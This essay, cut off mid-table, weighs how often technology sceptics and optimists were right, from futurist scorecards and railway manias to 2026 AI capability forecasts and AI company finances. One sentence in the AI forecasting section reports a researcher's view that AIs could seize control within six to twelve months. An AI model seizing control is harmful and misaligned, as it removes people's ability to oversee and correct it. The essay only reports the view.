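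The programmer Dan Luu came to a much harsher conclusion. He took his futurists from a Wikipedia list and found that 10% of Patrick Dixon's predictions were right, 7% of Ray Kurzweil's and 3% of Michio Kaku's. Other futurists on the list were too vague to score or had predicted events too far in the future. A widely repeated article had claimed 86% for the same list of Kurzweil's predictions. Karnofsky cites other scorers whose results for Kurzweil fall between 7% and 86%. They found that his 1999 predictions for 2009 were right about as often as wrong, but those for 2019 were wrong almost three times as often as right.

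The two men studied different people and asked different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether bold predictions come true often enough to deserve attention, and a 45% success rate is good for that purpose. Luu wanted to know whose methods to trust. He concluded that poor forecasters apply one big idea, such as exponential progress, to every subject, while better ones know a subject in depth and learn from their mistakes. His evidence about the better forecasters is weaker because, as he admits, he picked them from memory. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, got every prediction right, mostly by making cautious ones and betting against other people's bold claims.

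Both collections consist mostly of forecasts that were too hopeful. Asimov expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road by 2014, Clarke expected robots all over Mars by 1983, and Kurzweil expected in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year.

### Doubts that nobody scored

These studies could hardly have found anything else, because they consist almost entirely of forecasts that something will happen. Mullins's data set contains no forecast that something would not happen. Only five of the 81 military forecasts are negative, all by Michael O'Hanlon. For example, he expected that battlefield networks would be unable to distribute images, which looks badly wrong now that soldiers watch live video from drones.

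Suppose a forecaster considers 1,000 ideas, predicts success for 100 and dismisses 900. If 45 of the 100 and 90 of the 900 succeed, the forecaster has been too hopeful 55 times and too doubtful 90 times. A study that scored only the 100 predictions of success would make the forecaster look too hopeful overall.

The scorers add to the problem by discarding forecasters' doubts. Mullins's rules exclude any statement that something "may" or "could" happen, while Kott and Perconti removed the qualifications, turning "it is possible, if research succeeds" into a flat prediction.

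Kott and Perconti call the lack of any count of missed technologies a more serious limitation than the vagueness of the forecasts. Funk began such a count by listing eight technologies that never appeared among the magazine's breakthroughs, although each had sales of more than $10 billion by 2015. They include smartphones ($400 billion), cloud computing ($175 billion) and tablet computers ($60 billion). He found them in the business press and did not claim that the list was complete. Their omission doesn't clearly show doubt, since the editors may never have considered them. It is similarly hard to tell from the record whether penicillin was neglected or rejected in the 1930s.

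Balanced tests exist, but they are small or cover narrower questions. In 1981 a panel judged 18 developments in mental health care, expecting nine to happen and nine not to. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 judgements had proved right, according to Kott and Perconti. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

A newer approach is to test statistical models on every case, including those where nothing happened. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) does this with 2,393 predictions, each giving the chance that a given capability would advance in a given year between 2005 and 2023. The simplest model used only the capability's own history. Adding twenty measures of the products on the market made the predictions worse in most years, and when the larger model predicted a high chance of an advance, advances came less often than predicted. Statistical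 models can therefore also err towards hope when they use market activity to predict progress.

Another possibility is to use the critical success index, which counts both kinds of error. It divides the correct predictions by the total of correct predictions, false alarms and misses. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) reviews earlier work by Richard Klavans and Kevin Boyack, who forecast which of about 100,000 groups of research papers would grow over three years. They passed a target of 25% on this index in six of nine fields. A score of 25% means three false alarms or misses for every correct prediction. *Sealed bets* reports finding very few forecasts of this kind that researchers had fixed in advance and later judged.

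### The answer by field

| Field | Which way forecasters erred | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and communications | Little excess hope, and they missed some very large markets | About 80% right in Albright; all eight of Funk's missed technologies |
| Vehicles, weapons, materials and other physical technology | Towards hope | 50% or less in Albright; an average of 0.65 in Kott and Perconti |
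| Space | Mixed | Two NASA documents with 34 successes in 65 forecasts in Mullins; Clarke's Mars robots |
| New commercial markets | Towards hope | Four of Funk's 33 breakthroughs above $10 billion |
| The economy and social effects | Often wrong, in no clear direction | Under 20% right in Mullins; lower accuracy for effects in Wise |

The first row fits the history of the personal computer, since even enthusiasts in 1983 underestimated how many machines people would buy. The difference between the first two rows is the most reliable finding here, because studies with different forecasters, judges and rules all found it. It is better evidence about which forecasts came true than about which doubts did.

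The answer may also depend on who is forecasting. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that educated opinion usually underestimates what will become possible, while futurists judge what is possible more accurately but expect it too soon. This is an impression from reading history rather than a count, but it would explain why studies of futurists find too much hope, while books of quotations from eminent people show too much doubt.

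Insiders have reasons to be hopeful. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how programme managers in the US military compete for money and exaggerate what their systems will do. Sincere experts can also lean towards hope. *Past speculations of the future* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of two large surveys that asked experts about future technology, in Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. Those who rated themselves most knowledgeable about a subject tended to be more optimistic than those who claimed to know somewhat less.

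## From the odds to a decision

An unbiased forecaster might correctly give a project a one in twenty-five chance of success. Whether to fund it still depends on its cost and the value of success, so a sceptic who is right that a project will probably fail can still be wrong to refuse it.

The standard calculation multiplies the probability of success, *p*, by the value of success, *V*, and subtracts the cost, *X*:

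expected value = *pV* − *X*

This is the average gain or loss per project for someone who could back many similar ones. It is positive whenever *p* is greater than *X*/*V*, the break-even probability. If success is worth twenty times the cost, the project breaks even at a 5% chance of success. Someone who objects that it "will probably fail" is claiming only that *p* is below one half.

### Paying for a pilot first

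Suppose a company is considering a plant that would make cement in a new way. The plant would cost $50 million, has a 4% chance of working, and would be worth $1 billion if it worked. The expected value is $40 million minus the $50 million cost, a loss of $10 million, so the company should not build it.

The company could build a small pilot first. Imagine 1,000 such projects, of which 40 would succeed at full scale. An accurate pilot gives a good result for 36 of those 40, and also for 96 of the 960 that would fail. The company builds only the 132 plants with good results, which costs $6.6 billion, and the 36 that work are worth $36 billion. Averaged over all 1,000 projects, the gain is $29.4 million each before paying for the pilots. The table shows what remains after paying for pilots of different price and accuracy.

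| Pilot | Good results among the 40 that would succeed | Good results among the 960 that would fail | Chance of success after a good result | Value per project, $5 million pilot | Value per project, $20 million pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 36 | 96 | 27% | +$24.4 million | +$9.4 million |
| Middling | 32 | 320 | 9% | +$9.4 million | −$5.6 million |
| Vague | 24 | 480 | 4.8% | −$5 million | −$20 million |

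A good result from the vague pilot raises the chance of success only from 4% to 4.8%, still below the 5% break-even point. The company should refuse to build even after a good result, so any money spent on the pilot is wasted.

With the sharp pilot, the programme is an excellent investment even though almost three-quarters of the full-sized plants fail. Newspapers could report that 96 useless plants had cost $4.8 billion, and a sceptic who predicted failure for all 1,000 projects would be right 964 times.

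Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, consider a start-up with a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion. It needs $11 million, more than its expected value of $10 million, so it isn't worth funding all at once. But a test that could raise the chance to 10% would be worth up to $8.9 million. A cheaper test also makes bigger projects possible. If the test cost $5.5 million, the second stage could cost up to $45 million. They cite industry estimates that the cost of first testing an internet company fell from about $5 million to under $50,000 in a decade, largely because companies could rent computing power. Investors then moved towards businesses that are cheap to test, whether or not society needs them most, and away from cancer drugs and clean energy, which are slow and expensive to test.

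A pilot is valuable only if the funder will stop after a bad result. The Rockefeller Foundation increased its grants for penicillin as the evidence improved, and the genome project's planners put off the expensive part. But the nuclear aircraft programme continued for five years after its ground test showed that the reactor needed more shielding, and Congress set its synthetic fuel targets without a pilot stage.

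The formula is also easy to abuse, because a promoter can justify almost any project by raising *V*. One precaution is to repeat the calculation with the forecasting errors of past projects. If the cement plants cost 40% more than planned and delivered 34% less, like the average railway Flyvbjerg studied, the sharp pilot would be worth $14.5 million instead of $29.4 million. The $5 million version would still be worth its cost, but the $20 million one would not.

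### Did inventors' long shots pay?

*The Return to Independent Invention* (Astebro, 2003) calculated the returns on 1,091 inventions from the Canadian Innovation Centre's files. Only 75 reached the market, and 60% of those lost money, so about 30 made a profit, under 3% of the total. Yet six inventions returned more than 1,400%, and someone who had paid for all 1,091 would have earned 11.4% a year before tax.

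So a portfolio in which 97% of the projects lost money made a profit overall, as the expected-value argument predicts. But early-stage venture capital funds and high-risk shares have earned more over the long run. Some classes of invention that an investor could have identified beforehand did significantly better than the average, so it was worth being selective. The average is also fragile because it depends heavily on six cases. Inventors' incomes are similarly uneven in the United States. *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) found that the top 1% of 1.2 million inventors received more than 22% of the income.

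Most inventors have only one invention. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014) describes an analysis of 22,000 American start-ups with venture capital. The founders' shares ended up worthless in almost three-quarters of them, but a few enormous successes raised their average value to $5.8 million. An investor with stakes in hundreds of these companies can count on something like the average, but a founder can't, because she has only one company, and she usually accepts a low salary to run it. The same odds can therefore justify both an investor's decision to fund a company and her friends' advice to keep her job.

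People also tend to overrate long shots. In *Skewness Seeking*, Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto (2022) asked 148 Canadian students and 131 executives on courses in France to make a series of choices between safer and riskier lotteries. Both groups took more risks when a lottery offered a small chance of a large prize, even with the same average payout and variance. The main causes were optimism and a tendency to overweight small probabilities, and neither group enjoyed risk for its own sake. In one of the paper's examples, a lottery with equal chances of paying 50, 10 or nothing is worth 20 on average, but a moderately optimistic person values it at 24.6 and so turns down a guaranteed 22.

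Inventors make costly mistakes of this kind. In a sample of 820 from the Canadian programme, about half kept spending time on their projects after the analysts told them to stop, and almost a third kept spending money. They got little or nothing for it. The evaluation was cheap, at 262 Canadian dollars in 1995 according to Astebro and Bernhardt, but it could save money only for inventors willing to act on a bad result.

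### Funding for hits

Some funders build their strategy around rare successes. Holden Karnofsky made the case for this in a 2016 post on "hits-based giving" for Open Philanthropy, which he led at the time. He compared a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths with one that has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so a funder who cares only about lives saved should be indifferent between them.

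Karnofsky argues that the best grants will often be risky. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research that led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. One success on that scale could make up for many failures. Governments and companies have to justify their spending to voters or shareholders, which leaves unpopular ideas to philanthropists. He therefore rejects some rules that are sensible elsewhere, such as demanding strong evidence or deferring to experts, and expects that outsiders will often think his organisation overconfident.

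This reasoning can excuse any failure. If nine grants in ten are expected to fail, no single failure counts against the funder, and criticism from experts starts to look like a sign of a good bet. To prevent this, Karnofsky would take it as a bad sign if no expert agreed, and he wants staff to study the objections, admit their uncertainty and consider how much harm a misguided project could do. These are good habits, but outsiders cannot easily check whether staff follow them.

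Peter Hurford argued in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016) that a funder who is bad at choosing gives money away almost at random, and will do about as well as the average charity, which may be worse than the best proven one. The famous successes may also have been accompanied by many more failures. Karnofsky had acknowledged this in a footnote, but had argued that few philanthropists were prominent in those fields, so his examples did not come from a huge pool. To settle the matter, Hurford proposed counting all the successes of the ten largest foundations from 1975 to 2000 and dividing by everything they had spent. He offered $1,500 for the work, and later $2,000, but gave up in 2017 because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants.

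A funder can still make the strategy testable by stating in advance what counts as a hit and how often to expect one. With a hit rate of 10%, a funder has a 35% chance of no hits in ten grants, so ten failures prove little. The chance of no hits falls to 12% after 20 grants and 4% after 30, when bad luck becomes hard to believe as an explanation. With a hit rate of 1%, it takes about 300 grants for the chance to fall that low.

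Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that failure rates alone can't show whether a funder is bold or careless, because both kinds have many failures. They suggest looking at the successes. American start-ups that got their first venture capital in boom years between 1984 and 2004 failed more often than others, but those that reached the stock market had higher valuations, and their patents were more numerous and more widely cited. This pattern fits bold investment, since careless investment would have produced more failures without better successes.

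### Objections that fade and objections that last

A doubtful project is a better bet if the objections to it are likely to go away, as complaints about poor performance often do. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, written for the research group AI Impacts, argues that the first version of a new technology almost always has little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first flight across it ended in a crash landing in Ireland. Inventors usually get a first version to work by sacrificing everything except the one ability they need, which leaves many easy improvements to make afterwards. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but about every six months for more than 15 years after the first laser in 1960. The first nuclear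 weapon was an exception because wartime urgency and a shortage of materials forced its builders to make something usable at once.

Korzekwa gives roughly even odds that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong. His examples also come mainly from a list of candidates for sudden leaps in technology, so nearly all of them succeeded. Failed technologies have poor first versions too. The nuclear jet engine fits his description, but it never powered an aircraft. A poor first version is therefore weak evidence either way, and a better guide is whether engineers can fix its faults. They could improve a laser's materials and mirrors, but they could protect a crew from a reactor's gamma rays only with heavy shielding, and changing the shielding material would save little weight.

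Unit costs fall when each unit is small and factories make many of them. Engineers had the idea for virtual reality headsets in the 1950s, for example, but the sensors, displays and batteries cost too much for decades, according to the pioneer Jaron Lanier, whom Gwern quotes in *Timing Technology*. The phone industry then made such parts cheap. The founder of the headset company Oculus later estimated that someone could have built its product for about $500 by 2008. Large structures built one at a time don't get cheaper in this way, and Flyvbjerg's records show no fall in their cost overruns over the decades.

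Sceptics who appeal to physical limits have a stronger case, though they can overlook something. Radio waves travel in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth should have stopped a signal from Europe from reaching America. Guglielmo Marconi tried anyway and succeeded, because an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, then unknown, reflects the waves back down.

The objection that nobody wants a product is harder to judge. Critics once cited videophones as proof that engineers misunderstand people, who supposedly didn't want to be seen during a call. Gwern argues that the early videophones weren't good enough, and by 2012 his aunt was using her iPhone to see her daughter half a continent away. Low demand for a bad product therefore doesn't rule out high demand for a better one. But headsets are still far less common than games consoles even though their components are now cheap,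 so doubts about demand for them remain after doubts about cost have faded.

| Objection | It faded for | It lasted for | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It performs badly | Lasers | Nuclear aircraft | Whether each version is better than the last |
| Each one costs too much | DNA sequencing | Synthetic fuels | Whether costs fall as output grows |
| A physical limit rules it out | Transatlantic radio | The aircraft's shielding | Whether anyone has a way round the limit |
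| Nobody wants it | Video calls | American videotex | Whether people pay for it after a free trial |
| A rival is better | Penicillin from mould | Light-field cameras | How fast the rival is improving |

These cases are hand-picked, but the records of the Canadian inventions and the Chicago start-ups also suggest that doubts about rivals or the market are worth taking seriously. A lack of demand or a better rival probably deserves more weight than a clumsy prototype.

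### The right product at the wrong time

Gwern argues that forecasters often foresee a product correctly but cannot tell when it will become practical, which makes the forecast nearly useless to an entrepreneur. His main evidence is a 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers described something close to ordinary life in the 2000s, including pocket computers. Few of them got rich from these ideas. The company General Magic had a similar vision of small networked touchscreens a year later, but Apple and Google made the fortunes from smartphones. Pets.com, which sold pet supplies online, collapsed in the dot-com crash, but Chewy, a company with much the same idea, went public in 2019 with billions in revenue.

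Gwern chose these cases because they impressed him, and his claim that such forecasts "almost always" get the date wrong is too strong. About a third of long-range forecasts in the scored samples came within 30% of the right date. That record is still a poor basis for an investment with only a few years of funding.

Delay also lowers the value of success, because a later gain is worth less than the same gain now. If the cement plants paid off only after 20 years, and the company could earn 7% a year elsewhere, the $1 billion would be worth about $258 million today. Even the sharp pilot would then be worth just $2.7 million, so the company should not pay $5 million for it. A sceptic who accepted every claim about the technology but expected the payoff to take 20 years would be right to refuse.

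Researchers are badly placed to give this warning. The founder of Oculus said that people who study virtual reality are unlikely to publish a paper concluding that they should have no job for 20 years. Gwern cites Japan's Fifth Generation computer project as a boondoggle of this kind.

His remedy is to use early work to find out what stands in the way, and to return to a failed idea when that obstacle has gone. He compares this to Thompson sampling, a machine-learning method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. The method tries each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. Each failure makes another attempt less likely, but never impossible. A string of failures therefore justifies a funder in spending less on an idea and looking at it less often, but not in ruling it out for good. The difficulty is that each attempt may ruin the person who makes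 it, even though everyone gains if one succeeds.

### When the technology succeeds and the investors lose

Britain's railways succeeded on a scale few technologies have matched, but many of the people who paid for them lost heavily. Parliament, which had to approve each line, authorised 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Railway spending peaked at about £44 million in 1847, when the national budget was about £50 million. Almost all the railway money came from private individuals (Odlyzko 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*). Charlotte Brontë held shares that first sold for £50, rose to £120 and were worth £20 by the end of 1849. In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways an honour to the age but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures."

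By then, sceptics accepted that trains worked but questioned the demand for them. Odlyzko argues that reliable figures available at the time showed there would be too little traffic to produce the profits investors expected. Some economists dispute that share prices were irrational and explain them by dividends, growth and risk, but investors undoubtedly lost money. They also gave up the advantage of investing in stages. A line took several years to build, so they committed to the record mileage of 1846 before they could see how much the lines approved a year earlier would earn.

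Railway investors in the 1840s ignored the warnings partly because earlier sceptics had seemed to be wrong. Britain's smaller railway boom of the 1830s had also collapsed, but many of its lines became profitable within a few years. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, presents it as a rare speculative mania that rewarded its investors, and traces the delusions of the 1840s to that experience. Investors could truthfully say that sceptics had warned about the last railways too, but relying on that precedent lost them money. It was a much closer precedent than the telephone or the personal computer usually is, because it involved the same technology in the same country only ten years earlier.

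The public did better than the shareholders, but historians disagree about how much. William Quinn, quoted by Harford (2025) in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, blames the boom for an inefficient network that still causes problems. Odlyzko (2016) argues that central planners in the 1840s would probably have designed an even worse one, because they shared the period's mistaken ideas about railways. However, he told Harford that it is debatable whether the benefits of the 1860s boom to society exceeded the investors' losses.

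The fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s followed a similar course. Telecommunications companies spent around $100 billion on long-distance cables across the United States, while executives at WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate it would have grown about 300,000-fold in five years. Traffic was actually doubling about once a year, which gives a 32-fold increase over the same period. Most of the new fibre lay unused, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. The enthusiasts were right that the internet would need enormous capacity, and other companies later used the cables the first investors had paid for.

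Even without a bubble, innovators keep little of the value they create, because competitors copy them and prices fall. Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American companies kept 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that almost all the rest went to consumers. At that rate, an innovation worth $1 billion to society brings its owner $37 million. If it cost $50 million to develop, the company would lose money even if success were guaranteed, while a government acting for the public would gain $950 million. The *V* in the formula must therefore be the value to whoever is paying, and scepticism about an investment can be right for the company's shareholders but wrong for the country.

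## Applying the method to AI

The debate over AI in late 2026 mixes two sceptical claims. Some doubters say that AI systems will not gain certain abilities, and others say that companies will not earn back what they are spending on them. Takshashila's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), a paper from an Indian policy institute, treats these as separate questions. Britain's railways worked, but many of their investors lost money, so the two claims need to be scored separately.

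### Doubts about what AI would be able to do

In 2022 the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts on 172 questions, some of which would be answered within a few years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI and climate change or superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Institute has scored the first 38 questions to be resolved. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to each of four AI results that later occurred.

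| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

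The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters gave AI about a 1 in 43 chance of reaching gold as soon as it did, and specialists gave it about 1 in 12. Participants were forecasting the year, so they doubted the timing more than whether AI could reach gold at all, but only the timing could be checked.

If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the specialists'. But they weren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in AI models probably produced them all. It is safer to count them as one large misjudgement than as four.

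The same people were too hopeful about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, superforecasters by a factor of 32 and specialists by a factor of 60. The participants underrated computing and overrated physical equipment, as many earlier forecasters had, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their errors.

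Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

### Hopes that came late

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would outperform them within five years. In May 2025 Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Like Olsen's account of his remark about home computers, this explanation came years later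 from the person it protects. Even if it is accurate, his advice was wrong, because a hospital that stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have been short of them in 2021.

Company executives made dated promises about driverless cars in the same period:

| Who, and when | The promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive took place by then |
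| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels will carry paying passengers in 2021 | Argo AI, the developer Ford was backing, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of the taxi service Lyft, 2016 | Private car ownership will all but end in big American cities by 2025 | It did not |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in 2025, with an employee in each car |

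Driverless cars did arrive. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by spring 2025 it was selling about 250,000 rides a week in several cities. People who said in 2016 that cars would never drive themselves were wrong, but the cars came too late for anyone who had planned a business around the promised dates.

These hopes are hand-picked, unlike the tournament's questions, so they can't show how often promises about AI fail. They do suggest why some fail. A mathematics problem has an answer that somebody can check, and a wrong attempt does little harm. Besides reading scans, a radiologist talks to other doctors and takes responsibility for the diagnosis, and a car has to handle rare situations without killing anyone. Forecasters have tended to underrate AI on tests and to expect it to take over whole jobs sooner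 than it has.

### Forecasts that are still open

The main dispute about AI capabilities is now about when AI will take over AI research. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* described this happening in 2027, has published dated forecasts and revised them both later and earlier. The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Every later revision moved the dates earlier. The table shows the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose dates are usually the earliest in the group.

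| When he held the view | Forecast | Time away |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Even odds of fully automated coding by late 2029 | Almost 4 years |
| April 2026 | Even odds of fully automated coding by mid-2028 | About 2 years |
| August 2026 | Even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 | Under 2½ years |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 | About a year |

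The April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The last two rows set a harder target than the first two, so the forecast moved even more than the dates suggest. This milestone has been getting closer, which is a better sign than the nuclear aircraft's first flight, which was always about five years away. Forecasts can still converge on the wrong date.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define the superhuman researcher milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their forecasts for both milestones assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

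Their biggest reason for revising was a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the details. METR combined many tests into one score and estimated that the score of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that by October 2026 AI itself accounted for about 80% of the extra speed.

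Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, even the boldest version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The model's estimate may have been too low, or METR's may be too high. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, the increase in speed ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. With the same 80% share, that would mean a speed-up due to AI of 1.08 to 2.5 times. METR's public version also omits the evidence for one important step, that growth in computing power cannot explain the change. Most of the tests also have clear goals and checkable answers, and AI has always looked strongest on tasks of that kind.

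Other forecasters also changed their views. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could seize control within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain. A good record on short-term questions does not show who is right about such dangers, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between its participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

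As of December 2026, the doubt that AI could do difficult mathematics has proved wrong, and the doubt that it can help much with its own development is proving wrong. A sceptic can still reasonably doubt that it will replace researchers by the end of 2027, or that other workplaces will adopt it as fast as its abilities grow. Takshashila thinks adoption is the real limit, because it "happens at human speed."

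### What the two largest AI companies earn and owe

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its accounts because it was selling shares to the public. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private, so its figures come from leaks to journalists.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
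| Operating profit as a share of revenue, after adjustments | 15% | −109% |
| Money in hand | $146.6 billion, including a credit line | $130 billion, reported in December |

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) draws on the company's filing of 2 November. Third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, but growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter. Including pay in shares and a charge for matching employees' donations, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company blamed this mostly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss of $23.3 billion is less alarming than it looks, since most of it was an accounting charge on notes that can be converted into shares.

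Anthropic's spending commitments matter more. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within twelve months, roughly equal to a year of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 to $175 billion in expected computing payments that the $895.4 billion doesn't include.

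OpenAI's revenue grew faster than its adjusted operating loss, which rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI's revenue isn't strictly comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

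The more recent news about OpenAI is worse. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its own expectations. The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, and at that rate $130 billion would last just under three years. OpenAI responds that it is growing rapidly and that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

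### The case that it is a bubble

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is the AI industry in a bubble?* uses the financial definition of a bubble, in which prices greatly exceed what long-term fundamentals justify. People also use the word for the broader complaint that companies are building more than customers will ever pay for.

The strongest argument for scepticism about AI is that the industry earns too little to justify its spending. Dubach, in *AI Capex Arms Race*, cites a calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needs $600 billion of revenue a year to justify its infrastructure. Dubach put actual revenue at $50 to $100 billion, but Anthropic and OpenAI alone have since passed that, earning about $108 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. Spending has also grown. Dubach expected the four biggest American spenders to invest $610 to $665 billion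 in 2026, and Sterling (2026), in *Bubble or Boom?*, reports that by the autumn they were planning $720 to $740 billion.

To reach $600 billion, the two companies' combined revenue would have to grow 5.6-fold. That would take a little over a year at 47% growth a quarter, and four and a half years at 10%. At OpenAI's reported growth since September, revenue would never reach that level. Revenue from other companies that sell AI would help close the gap, but Cahn first published the $600 billion figure in 2024, so the sum needed today is probably higher.

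The investor Michael Burry also criticises the accounts, arguing that AI chips lose their value faster than their owners assume. Spread over five years, $100 billion of chips costs $20 billion a year. If a better chip makes them uneconomic after three years, the cost rises to about $33 billion a year, and apparent profits may disappear. Dubach doesn't know whether Burry's exact figure is right but thinks he is right about the direction of the error.

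Borrowing makes any mistake more dangerous. The software company Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, spent $23.7 billion more than it took in during its last financial year and had $129.5 billion of debt at the end of May, according to the AI critic Ed Zitron's *The AI Industry Is Losing* (Where's Your Ed At). Mills (2026), in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, found financiers saying openly in October that the spending did not look likely to pay off. Sterling notes that share prices have already fallen in China, where an index dominated by technology companies lost about 40% between midyear and late October.

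### The case that it is not

The economist Carlota Perez described a pattern in which investors build a new general-purpose technology too fast and the revenue comes too late. The journalist Derek Thompson thinks 2026 looks like a rare exception to this pattern, because revenue surged along with spending. Anthropic's revenue doubled in two months, and OpenAI was reportedly adding a billion dollars of annualised revenue a week. The payments company Stripe said that AI companies were growing faster than any earlier generation of companies it had seen.

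This argument was good when he made it, but it is weaker now. At a billion dollars a week, OpenAI would have added more than $8 billion between the end of September and the end of November, but it added roughly nothing. Two months is a short time, however, and Anthropic's growth of 47% in one quarter would be extraordinary in any other industry.

Dubach answers the point about chips with the usual argument that cheaper AI will multiply demand. Processing a million tokens, the word fragments companies use to measure AI use, cost about $20 at GPT-3's launch in 2020 and about $0.07 on a comparable model by early 2026, roughly 280 times less. But revenue grows only if use rises faster than prices fall. So far it has, although Anthropic says price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

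A third group accepts the word *bubble* but sees some good in it. Takshashila calls AI a productive bubble, whose infrastructure will probably outlast the firms that paid for it, and Kiplinger's *The Risks of an AI Bubble* says it is not entirely a bad thing. That may reassure the public, but on this view the sceptics are still right about the investors.

Defenders can also point to the stock market. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest share sale ever (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualised revenue (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026), and by early December the shares stood 45% higher. This refutes the claim that investors would refuse to pay, but it doesn't show that they will earn their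 money back, because a share price is itself a forecast.

### Testing the comparisons

Both sides use history as evidence, so their comparisons should face the earlier checks.

| Comparison | What fits | What does not |
|---|---|---|
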